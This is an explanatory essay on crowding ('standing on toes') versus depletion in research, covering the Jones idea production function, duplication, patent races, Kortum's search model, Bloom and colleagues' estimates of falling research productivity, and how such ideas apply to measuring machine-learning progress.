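# Standing-on-toes effects in research, and whether better machine-learning models are getting harder to find

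## What it means for research to get crowded or harder

Economists who study innovation use "standing on toes" (or "stepping on toes") for the claim that researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles what they discover. In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu estimated that this effect was strong in machine learning and made better models harder to find as the field grew.

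Research can slow down because a field is crowded or because its good ideas are running out, and the two are easy to confuse. Output per researcher falls in both cases, and a chart of the fall can look identical. But the remedies differ. Hiring more slowly would raise output per researcher in a crowded field, but not in one that is merely depleted, where the same number of researcher-years would produce the same progress whether spread over one year or ten. Telling the two apart requires an equation and, before that, careful choices about what to count.

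### Counting effort and output

Research effort, written S, is the amount of research that a field does in a period. Counting researchers leaves out laboratories and machines, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. They call the result the "effective" number of researchers, meaning the number the budget could hire if it were all spent on wages. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist costs $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist costs $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 people in each year, though those in 2000 presumably have far better equipment.

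Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and a generation later it takes 10,000 researchers to get the same 5% a year, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

People who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find often disagree about whether to measure progress in percentages. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort in US agriculture stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Since yields started near 100 bushels and ended near 150, their annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research was as productive as before if progress is measured in bushels, but a third less productive if it is measured in percentage growth.

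Bloom and colleagues use percentages because growth theory does. They concede that this is a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* adds another defence. The tools that a given research budget buys improve as the economy grows, so under fairly ordinary assumptions a constant *effective* number of researchers should be able to sustain constant percentage growth. People also plan around percentages, for example when they expect computers to double in speed every few years. That seems a good enough reason to keep the convention, as long as readers remember that "harder to find" then means that the old percentage growth rate is harder to sustain.

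### The equation and its two notations

The standard tool is an idea production function, an equation for how fast a technology improves given the effort behind it and the level it has already reached. The version in common use goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it (with a different letter for effort) as

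(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·S^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, bushels per acre, or the productivity of a whole economy. dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time, so the left-hand side is the growth rate. On the right, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress at a given moment responds to effort, and the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly percentage improvement gets harder as the technology advances.

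Multiply both sides by A and the same equation becomes

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·S^λ, with φ = 1 − β

Many economists prefer this form, in which the left-hand side is the absolute gain. The substance is the same, but anyone comparing papers has to convert between β and φ. A β of 1 corresponds to a φ of 0, and a low β corresponds to a high φ.

Jones wrote his equation to correct the growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990. In Romer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers would sustain exponential growth forever, and the growth rate would rise as researchers were added. But Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that populations grew in the twentieth century and growth rates did not rise with them. Setting β above 0 removes this conflict, because steady growth then requires a research effort that keeps expanding.

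### Toes, shoulders and the fishing pond

Standing on toes is the case where λ is below 1. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls it "stepping on toes" and attributes it to duplication. When more people do research at the same time, more of them look for the same thing, by accident or in a race for a patent, and average output drops. The size of the effect depends on how many people are working now, so the crowding would ease at once if half of them stopped.

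The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the number of new ideas that each researcher produces. If φ is above 0, past discoveries raise that number, and economists say that researchers are standing on the shoulders of their predecessors. If φ is below 0, past discoveries lower it, which economists call fishing out. Jones, in his later survey *Growth and Ideas*, compares this to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Reducing the number of researchers does not reverse this effect.

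Both processes can happen at once. A new algorithm gives later researchers a technique to use, but it also leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. φ measures the net effect, so a φ near 0 could mean that both processes are weak or that both are strong and cancel out.

Percentage research productivity falls whenever β is above 0, and β is above 0 whenever φ is below 1. So when φ is between 0 and 1, earlier work helps later researchers, yet each percentage point of improvement takes more research than the last. A finding that "ideas are getting harder to find" in the percentage sense is therefore not, by itself, evidence that past discoveries make new ones harder to make. Clancy's imaginary cooks are at the lower end of this range, where φ = 0. They invent one recipe a year whether the world has 10 recipes or 100, so the growth rate of recipes drops from 10% to 1% even though no cook has become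 worse at the job.

### What doubling does

Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, and their number doubles overnight to 200. The technology level A has had no time to change, so the immediate effect depends only on λ, and the rate of progress is multiplied by 2^λ.

| λ | Progress multiplied by | New growth rate | Output per researcher | Staff needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
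| 1 | 2 | 20% | unchanged | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 14.1% | 0.71 of the old level | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 11.5% | 0.57 of the old level | 32 times |

At λ = 0.2, the first hundred researchers produce 10 percentage points of growth and the second hundred add 1.5. The last column shows how much the staff must grow to double the speed of research. At λ = 0.5 doubling the speed takes four times the staff, which is expensive but possible, while at λ = 0.2 it takes thirty-two times the staff, more people than most fields could find.

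Next hold the staff at 100 and wait until the technology has doubled. Crowding has not changed, so any difference comes from β.

| β | φ | Absolute gain per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | doubles | stays at 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up by 41% | falls to 7.1% |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | falls to 5% |
| 2 | −1 | halves | falls to 2.5% |

Only the bottom row shows fishing out in the strict sense. In the row for β = 0.5, each researcher makes more absolute progress per year than before, but the growth rate still drops by almost a third.

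### Returns to research

The ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is the number of times a technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. The growth rate holds steady when the slowdown from a rising A cancels the speedup from a rising S, which happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of S. A then grows r times as fast as S. If r is 0.5 and effort grows by 10% a year, the technology's growth eventually settles at 5% a year.

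Fields with very different levels of crowding and depletion can have the same r. A field with no crowding and severe depletion (λ = 1, β = 2) has an r of 0.5, and so does a field with severe crowding and mild depletion (λ = 0.2, β = 0.4). If effort grows at 10% a year in both, both improve at 5% a year, and an observer couldn't tell from those two trends alone which field was which.

A sudden doubling of staff, on top of the usual expansion, would distinguish the two fields. Growth in the uncrowded field jumps from 5% to 10%, but the easy gains are used up quickly and half of the increase is gone after about four years. Growth in the crowded field rises only to 5.7%, and half of that much smaller increase remains after about thirty years. Both technologies eventually end up 41% above the path they would otherwise have followed. Steady trends can therefore identify r, but estimating λ requires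 a period when effort has changed and A has not yet caught up.

The same difficulty arises with research productivity, because a given fall in it is compatible with different amounts of crowding. Dividing the Jones equation by S gives research productivity as θ·A^(−β)·S^(λ−1), which falls as the technology advances (if β is above 0) and as effort expands (if λ is below 1). Suppose effort has grown sixteenfold while the growth rate stayed level, so research productivity is one-sixteenth of what it was. If λ is 1, the advance of the technology explains the whole drop. If λ is 0.5, crowding and the advance of the technology each account for a factor of four. If λ is 0.2, crowding accounts for a factor of about nine, and everything else for a factor of less than two.

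The value of r also depends on what counts as effort. In computer chess, the example Erdil and colleagues use, one could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on programs that play games. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base. Since r is the growth of the technology divided by the growth of effort, the faster-growing count gives a lower r for the same history.

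### What A can be in machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them until the program does well on examples. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed method of scoring. A typical benchmark is a collection of photographs that the model has to label. The state of the art is the best result that anyone has published on a benchmark by a given date, so it never gets worse and stays the same until someone publishes a better result.

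Benchmark scores are an awkward choice for A because accuracy stops at 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has raised its accuracy by about 6% and halved its errors. The next halving, from 95% to 97.5%, raises accuracy by less than 3%. Progress therefore appears to slow if we track accuracy but stay steady if we track errors. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing whichever version of the series should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This is sensible, though the analyst has to know a good deal in advance. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) built an aggregate index of the state of the art from many benchmarks and found roughly constant exponential growth over long periods, so at least some constructions behave as the equation requires.

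In principle, this choice of scale affects β and r but not λ. At any given level of technology, changing the scale multiplies measured progress by the same factor however many people are working, so doubling their number has the same proportional effect. But if one analyst uses the square of another's A, the first analyst's β will be half as large and r twice as large. Estimates of r from different measures are therefore hard to compare, and in this respect they deserve more suspicion than estimates of λ.

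Compute, the computation used to train a model or run an experiment, is a further complication, because a laboratory can often beat the state of the art by using more of it on a known method, without any new idea. Algorithmic efficiency excludes such gains by measuring how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new method needs 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Erdil and colleagues trace it for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its developers kept reducing the computation it needed to reach the same playing strength, with a visible jump in 2020 when they introduced neural networks. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion piece from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and his co-authors worked, combines hardware and algorithmic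 efficiency into "effective compute". A developer with four times the hardware budget and twice the algorithmic efficiency has eight times the effective compute.

Efficiency is the better A for a study of ideas, but it doesn't completely separate the contribution of researchers from that of compute, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that use compute. An analyst who counts only researchers will credit them with gains that came from a growing stock of chips. But if a laboratory doubles its staff and not its chips, each researcher gets half as many experiments, and the drop in output per researcher will look like crowding even if no two people worked on the same idea.

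## Why an extra researcher may add less than the last one

Growth models usually assume that λ is below 1 and justify this with a remark about duplication. For example, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models discoveries as arriving as if there were S^λ researchers instead of S, because some researchers repeat one another's findings. But several other things can also lower the output of an extra researcher, and some of them are not forms of crowding.

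Strictly, a cause counts as crowding only if the same number of researcher-years, with the same total machine time, would produce more when spread over ten years than when packed into one.

### Picking the same approach

Suppose a problem has ten equally promising approaches, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Any one researcher misses a particular approach with probability 0.9, so all N of them miss it with probability 0.9^N. The expected number of distinct approaches that somebody tries is therefore

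10 × (1 − 0.9^N)

| Researchers (N) | Distinct approaches tried | Chance that the next researcher tries a new one | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 35% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 12% | 0.29 |

The last column gives the percentage rise in distinct approaches for a 1% rise in researchers, which is what λ measures in the Jones equation. To calculate it, take the slope of the formula, multiply by N and divide by the number of approaches tried. The result is

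λ(N) = 0.105 × N × 0.9^N / (1 − 0.9^N)

where 0.105 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.9. So λ isn't a constant here. It starts near 1, when a lone newcomer is unlikely to bump into anyone, and heads towards zero as the field fills up. The Jones equation holds λ fixed for convenience, and an estimate from a field's early years could be much too optimistic about its later ones.

How much an extra researcher adds depends on the number of researchers relative to the number of approaches. If the problem had 100 approaches, ten researchers would try 9.6 of them on average, and the local exponent would be 0.95. A field can therefore grow a great deal without getting more crowded if new approaches open up as fast as researchers arrive.

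Duplication counts as strict crowding because the same ten researchers would try more approaches if they worked in turn. When all ten choose at once, they try 6.5 approaches on average. If five choose first and publish, and the other five choose from what is left, the average rises to about 7.7. If they go one at a time, they try all ten.

Researchers could also try all ten approaches at once if somebody assigned each of them a different one. λ would then be 1 up to the tenth researcher and 0 afterwards. But competing firms have good reason to hide what they are working on, and in a large field nobody could keep track of everyone's projects. Researchers also don't choose at random, and if they can all see which approach looks best and all choose it, the field tries only one approach no matter how many people it employs.

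A second attempt at the same approach can still be useful. If an attempt has only a 10% chance of success even when the approach is sound, a second independent attempt raises the chance to 19%, so it adds nearly as much as the first. The calculation with ten approaches assumes that one attempt is enough to show whether an approach works, which is more plausible for a quick experiment than for a difficult proof.

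### Racing for a prize

Firms may crowd into a problem even when they know others are already working on it. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which each firm pays for its research at the start and succeeds at a random date. A larger investment raises a firm's chance of success at every moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm ignores how its effort lowers its rivals' chances, so it invests more than is best for society given the number of competitors, and too many firms enter. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published related models around the same time.

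In a simplified version that uses a chance of success instead of a date, a solution is worth 100 both to society and to whoever wins the patent. Entering costs 20, and each entrant independently has a 50% chance of finding the solution. If several find it, one of them gets the patent at random.

| Firms in the race | Chance that someone succeeds | Added value of the last firm | Expected winnings per firm |
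|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 | 19.4 |

Two firms would be best for society, because a third costs 20 and adds only 12.5. But four enter, because each firm bases its decision on its own expected winnings, shown in the last column. The fourth firm expects to win 23.4, of which 6.25 is new value and about 17 would otherwise have gone to its rivals. The net gain to society is 35 with two firms and less than 14 with four.

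This depends on the winner capturing the full social value. If the patent were worth only 50 to its owner, a lone firm would expect to win 25 and would enter. With two firms, each would expect only 18.75, so the second would stay out even though society would be better off with two. A race can therefore produce too much research or too little, depending on the size of the private prize.

Racing gives firms a reason to enter a crowded field, but it does not by itself make λ less than 1. In Loury's model, the firms' chances of success at each moment add up. If they all moved on to a new problem whenever one of them won, twice as many firms would solve problems twice as fast, and λ would be exactly 1, because firms in the model make no partial progress and the losers have no unfinished work to throw away. If solving a problem instead took every firm exactly five years, a second firm would add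 nothing, and λ would be 0. Real projects are probably somewhere in between, and the crowding is worse the more work the losers have done when the winner finishes.

### Searching a fixed pool

Even a researcher with no competitors faces a rising standard to beat. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a growth model on this idea, treating research as a series of random draws from a pool of possible techniques. A working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), describes the puzzle behind the model. Over three decades, American industry came to employ many more scientists and engineers and manufacturing productivity kept rising, but the number of patents from domestic research stayed roughly flat.

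In the model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. Ideas are drawn from a pool that never changes, so the second draw has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1/3, and the i-th 1/i. The expected number of patents is 2.9 after ten draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in total research adds about the same number of patents, so a constant flow of patents requires research effort that grows exponentially.

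In Kortum's model, a steady flow of patents produces steady productivity growth only if each patent is, on average, the same percentage improvement on what came before. He proved that this happens only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed kind that economists often use for wealth. Productivity then grows at k times the growth rate of the total research ever done, where k is a constant. (Kortum writes this constant as λ, but it does not measure crowding.) He reports that estimates of k are generally below 0.1. If k is 0.1, a tenfold increase in the total research ever done raises productivity by only 26%.

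That sounds like a severe case of standing on toes, but translating the model into the Jones equation shows otherwise. If A equals total past research raised to the power k, then

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(−1/k)·S

The exponent on current effort is 1, and β is 1/k, which is at least 10 if k is at most 0.1. All of the difficulty comes from depletion and none from people searching at the same time, because the best of 100 draws is just as good, on average, whether 100 people draw once each or one person draws 100 times.

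Annual data can still make such a field look crowded when the field is young. Suppose researchers have made only ten draws in the past. Twenty draws this year would then bring about 60% more progress than ten would, and an economist who compared the two would estimate a λ of about 0.67. The estimate falls below 1 because the field uses up a large share of its easy gains within the year, not because researchers get in each other's way. After 1,000 past draws, twenty draws bring almost exactly twice the progress of ten. Machine learning has expanded quickly from a small base, so estimates from its annual data deserve some caution.

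The model also leaves out learning. Researchers draw blindly from the same pool however much they have already seen, and they can't choose which product to work on. Kortum made this simplification deliberately, and suggested letting each success improve the pool as a natural next step. A hundred people drawing at once would then learn less than one person drawing a hundred times in a row, because they couldn't use one another's results to decide where to look, and only this lost learning is crowding in the strict sense.

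### Steps that have to wait

As a simple example of lost learning, suppose each attempt to improve a program has a 50% chance of making it 10% better than the version the programmer started from. Ten attempts in a row, each starting from the latest version, make the program 63% better on average. If ten programmers instead work in parallel from the same version and their changes are incompatible, the team can keep only the best one and gains about 10%. If the changes are compatible, the team can merge them all and loses nothing. How crowded a field is therefore depends partly on whether its results can be combined, which varies a lot between kinds of research.

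Some steps take a fixed amount of time however many people work on them. A crop trial needs a growing season, and an engineer can't analyse an experiment that hasn't finished. Suppose a project consists of three months of waiting and nine months of work that any number of people can share. One person finishes in 12 months, two people in 7.5 and four in just over five, but no team finishes in under three. Computer scientists call a similar limit on splitting up a calculation Amdahl's law. The local exponent at each team size is the fraction of the project's duration spent on the shareable work, which is 0.75 for one person, 0.5 for three and 0.25 for nine.

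Waiting lowers λ in the strict sense for a single project, though not necessarily for a field. Newcomers can start a different trial while one group waits for its crops. Waiting limits a field only when it runs short of separate projects worth starting, or when everyone needs the same result before they can continue.

### Keeping a team together

Larger teams also spend more time talking to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. If each member spends 1% of working time keeping up with each colleague, a team of ten does the work of 9.1 undistracted people, a team of twenty does the work of 16.2, and a team of fifty does the work of 25.5. Beyond about fifty, adding people reduces total output. Real organisations avoid this by splitting into groups whose members mostly ignore the other groups, so the lost time grows more slowly than this arithmetic suggests.

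Larger teams are also harder to form. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, an organiser can form a team only if they already have a relationship with every member. If each relationship exists with a probability of 90%, a proposed team of ten is feasible about 35% of the time and a team of twenty about 12%.

Coordination overhead lowers λ in the strict sense, since it depends on how many people are working together now. It arises mostly inside organisations. Two laboratories that never communicate avoid it, but they are more likely to repeat each other's work. In the earlier example, ten uncoordinated researchers tried 6.5 different approaches. If they avoided all duplication by spending a tenth of their time in meetings, they would try nine. So some coordination is worthwhile, and a field's λ depends on both its size and how well it balances coordination against duplication.

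### Fewer machines and weaker recruits

Suppose a laboratory's output is proportional to the square root of its staff times the square root of its equipment. Doubling its staff alone raises output by 41%, while doubling both staff and equipment doubles output. For the same laboratory, an economist who counted only staff in the first case would report a λ of 0.5, and one who counted total inputs in the second would report a λ of 1.

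Thinly spread equipment is therefore not standing on toes in the strict sense. Measuring effort by spending, as Bloom and colleagues do, solves part of the problem because the budget includes the machines. It fails when the supply of machines is fixed and extra money only bids up their price, as may happen with the compute used in software research. It also fails when extra money goes to higher pay. If a doubled budget raises the salaries of a few scarce specialists, and the economist divides it by the general wage of educated workers, measured effort will double even though the amount of research has barely changed.

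Differences in ability also make λ hard to measure. Fields tend to attract the people who are best at them first, so later recruits may be less productive. If 100 researchers join a field of 100 and each is half as productive as the existing ones, output rises by 50% and λ appears to be 0.58, even though the newcomers haven't slowed anybody down. An economist who counted each newcomer as half a researcher would get a λ of 1. Ekerdt and Wu have tried to estimate how much of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from later recruits being less able.

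Scarce machines, weaker recruits and duplicated work can all make an extra researcher add less, but they have different remedies. Buying equipment and training people can fix the first two, but won't help when ten researchers are all trying the same approach. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know what will happen if a government doubles its research budget next year, since the results would be just as disappointing whichever was the cause.

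### When extra researchers help one another

The Jones equation allows λ to exceed 1. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, note in passing that this would happen if researchers working at the same time made one another more productive, beyond what they learn from past discoveries.

Shared tools can make research output grow faster than the number of researchers while a field is small. Suppose a field needs one full-time person to maintain the software and data that everyone else uses. If the field grows from two people to four, the number free to do research rises from one to three. Doubling the staff has tripled the research, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.6. When the field grows from 20 people to 40, the number free to do research rises from 19 to 39, which is only slightly more than double. Specialisation has a similar effect. In a tiny field everyone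 has to be a theorist, an experimenter and a programmer, and each new arrival lets the others concentrate on what they do best, but there is a limit to how finely a field can usefully divide its work.

Agrawal and colleagues give a more ambitious argument, based on combining ideas. A person who knows ten ideas can form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, counting single ideas and the empty set. Two people who each know ten different ideas can form 2,048 combinations if they work separately, and more than a million if they pool their ideas.

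Most combinations are worthless, so output rises much more slowly than their number. Agrawal and colleagues call the model's parameter for this θ (not the scale constant in the Jones equation). When θ is 0, discoveries grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, and a team of two finds exactly twice as much as one person would, which is no more than the two would find separately. When θ is 0.1, the pair finds three times as much as one person would, or 50% more than the two would find separately.

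Agrawal and colleagues offset this with two losses, which they both call stepping on toes. Members of the same team may know the same things, which makes the team effectively smaller, and different teams may make the same discovery. They also assume that θ shrinks to zero as knowledge accumulates, because there are eventually too many combinations for any method to search through. In the long run their equation has the same form as Jones's, with an exponent on researchers of at most 1. This is an assumption rather than a finding, but it matches the simpler arithmetic of shared tools. In both, the reasons for a λ above 1 are strongest when a field is small, and the reasons for a λ below 1 get stronger as it grows.

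### Too much research, or too little?

If discoveries are proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers, an extra researcher adds λ times what the average one produces. A small firm hires on the basis of the average. If λ is 0.5, a new employee therefore brings the firm twice as many discoveries as the field gains, because somebody else would have made half of them anyway. This duplication might seem to be a reason for society to pay for fewer researchers.

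Two other forces discourage research. Later inventors build on a discovery without paying for it, and customers often value a new product at more than its inventor can charge. Creative destruction, in which an inventor takes the profits of the product he makes obsolete, can encourage too much research, as duplication can. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams built a growth model with all four forces and chose its parameters to fit the economy. They found that the market typically does too little research, with exceptions only in cases involving the duplication effect.

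Such results depend on how the modeller describes the market. Kortum's model, which has no spillovers, gave the opposite answer, that there is too much research for a wide range of parameter values. The cause was market power, not racing. Firms with market power pay their production workers less than those workers contribute, which makes research look like the better career. Kortum thought adding spillovers would quite likely reverse the conclusion.

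*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* derives the social return without describing the market. Jones and Williams imagine that society moves one unit of output from consumption to research today, then cuts research tomorrow by just enough to return the stock of knowledge to its original path. The social return is the resulting extra consumption. It includes the output that the new knowledge makes possible, any change in the productivity of later research, and any change in the cost of producing the same knowledge later.

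Most economists had estimated the return differently, by comparing the productivity growth of industries with the share of their revenue that they spent on research. That method seems to ignore both crowding and spillovers, so one might expect it to go badly wrong. Jones and Williams show that in steady growth

true return = estimated return + (1 − λ) × growth rate of output

The error is small because two omitted effects cancel. If past knowledge makes research easier, today's discoveries help tomorrow's researchers, but they also lose value because the same discoveries will be easier to make tomorrow. The remaining error comes from crowding. When λ is below 1, each discovery takes more effort as total research effort expands, so making it early is more valuable.

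Society should expand research until its return falls to the real interest rate, which gives

optimal research ÷ actual research = estimated return ÷ (interest rate − (1 − λ) × growth rate of output)

The studies that Jones and Williams reviewed put the return on research at about 28% on average when they counted only an industry's own research, and at nearly 100% when they added research by its suppliers. With a return of 28%, an interest rate of 7% and no crowding, the optimal amount of research is four times the actual amount. Crowding raises that ratio, to about five if λ is 0.5 and output grows at 3% a year, because the estimated return already includes the damage from crowding. If extra research still earns 28% despite duplication, then duplication isn't a reason to avoid doing more.

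The answer changes if we don't trust the estimated returns and calculate the optimum from growth rates alone. In the same model, the optimal share of output to spend on research is λ times productivity growth, divided by the same denominator as before. With productivity growth of 1% a year, the optimal share is about 14% when λ is 1, 9% when λ is 0.5 and 4% when λ is 0.2. If a country spends 2.5%, its estimated return should be 40%, 20% or 8% in these three cases. So a λ of 0.2 is hard to reconcile with measured returns near 30%, at least if research is the source of all productivity growth and the regressions are sound. Jones and Williams assume that the regressions omit nothing important, which is a strong assumption for industry-level data.

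They also hold λ constant while research expands to four times its size. In the example with ten approaches, going from five researchers to twenty cut the local exponent from 0.76 to 0.29. If real research works the same way, the last part of the expansion would add much less than the formula implies. This objection weakens the exact figure of four more than it weakens the case for some expansion.

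One fashionable field can have too many researchers even when the economy as a whole has too few. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between a crowded field, where N people together produce 100 × √N, and an uncrowded one, where each person produces 10. If researchers earn the average output of their field, all 100 will end up in the crowded one, because the average there stays above 10 until the last of them arrives. Total output is then 1,000. Moving 75 of them to the uncrowded field would raise it to 1,250, even though those 75 would earn no more than before.

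## Falling output per researcher in industries and whole economies

The best-known measurements of output per researcher come from Bloom and colleagues, who circulated their paper in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, as Romer's model and many later ones assume. Jones had already pointed out that the US economy as a whole doesn't fit this assumption. Defenders of those models replied that a growing economy also makes more products, so the number of researchers per product may have stayed the same, and each product may still improve as easily as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured single products, diseases and firms as well as the whole economy.

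### Effort and output, case by case

In most of their cases, they estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This partly adjusts for ability, because if later recruits are less able and earn less, they add less to spending and each count as a fraction of a researcher.

The measure of output varies by case. For the whole economy, it is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured labour and capital do not account for, averaged over each decade. For computer chips, it is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year since 1971, so their result depends entirely on how fast research spending grew at about 40 chip makers and equipment suppliers. For crops,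 it is the growth of yields over the following five years, with yields smoothed to reduce the effect of weather.

Medicine needed different measures, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. For new drugs, output is the number the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. For a disease, output is the years of life saved by falling mortality, and effort is the number of publications or clinical trials on it. For firms on the US stock market, output is the growth of sales, market value, employment or sales per worker.

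The working paper's tables include the following results. The half-life is how long research productivity takes to halve.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Annual fall in research productivity | Half-life (years) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
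| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | 6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (rose 1.3%) | – | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% | 20 | – |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 0.6% | 116 | – |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 7.2% | 10 | – |
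| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

By 2014, each doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a bit less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. When λ is 1, β is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5 ÷ 1.5, or more than 3. Chips became harder to improve mostly because they had already improved so much. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that it was worth adding many more researchers despite their falling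 productivity.

The paper's abstract reports that ideas are getting harder to find across a broad range of cases, though its tables show cotton as an exception. Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but its productivity then fell steeply. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one by 2006.

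The firm-level figures deserve the least weight. Bloom and colleagues dropped any decade in which a firm shrank, although they found a similar decline when they kept those decades and set the growth rate to 1%. A bigger problem is that successful young firms grow quickly and then slow down as they mature, and the calculation counts this slowdown as a fall in research productivity even if the firm's laboratories are as productive as ever.

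### What a lower λ would do

All these values of β are calculated with λ set to 1, which attributes the whole fall in research productivity to the advance of the technology.

Bloom and colleagues said they made this choice because research spending already adjusts for weaker recruits, economists don't agree on a value for λ, and crowding may matter less when a field expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. They added that λ changes the size of the decline but not its direction. When they recalculated with λ at 0.75, the annual decline shrank from 5.3% to 4.1% for the economy and from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips.

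The point about weaker recruits covers ability but not duplication. The point about direction is right if the question is whether constant effort can sustain constant growth. It doesn't help to tell crowding from depletion, and 0.75 is a mild test. The Jones equation gives β for any other value:

β = (annual fall in research productivity − (1 − λ) × annual growth of effort) ÷ annual growth of the technology

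| Case | β if λ = 1 | β if λ = 0.5 | β if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Corn, seed research only | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

(The row for the economy uses the rates in the paper's text, where research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, effort grows by 4.3% and TFP by about 1.5%.)

For the US economy, a β of 3.4 means a φ of −2.4, which is severe fishing out. Each doubling of TFP would cut a researcher's absolute output by a factor of about five. But the same two series are also consistent with a λ of 0.2, which would make φ about −0.1 and mean that past discoveries have almost no net effect on how much later researchers find.

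Corn is different because crowding can't explain why its yield growth more than halved while research effort rose 23-fold. At worst, crowding makes the extra researchers useless, which would leave growth unchanged. So β for corn stays above 1 for any λ between 0 and 1.

Kluppel (2022) fitted Jones's model to Bloom and colleagues' data and found no evidence of fishing out. This is hard to reconcile with the long-run trends. By the formula above, the absence of fishing out would require a λ below about 0.16 for the US economy, and no positive λ would be consistent with it for corn. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho have also re-analysed data of this kind statistically.

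At least one of the cases, drug research, may involve crowding directly. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggestion by Akcigit and Liu that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. This is plausible, because a company that abandons a compound has little reason to tell its competitors why.

### Percentages or bushels

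The longest critique of the paper is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They object, among other things, that the conclusion depends on the unit used to measure progress. The number of transistors on a chip was rising more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If progress is measured in transistors added instead of percentage growth, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold.

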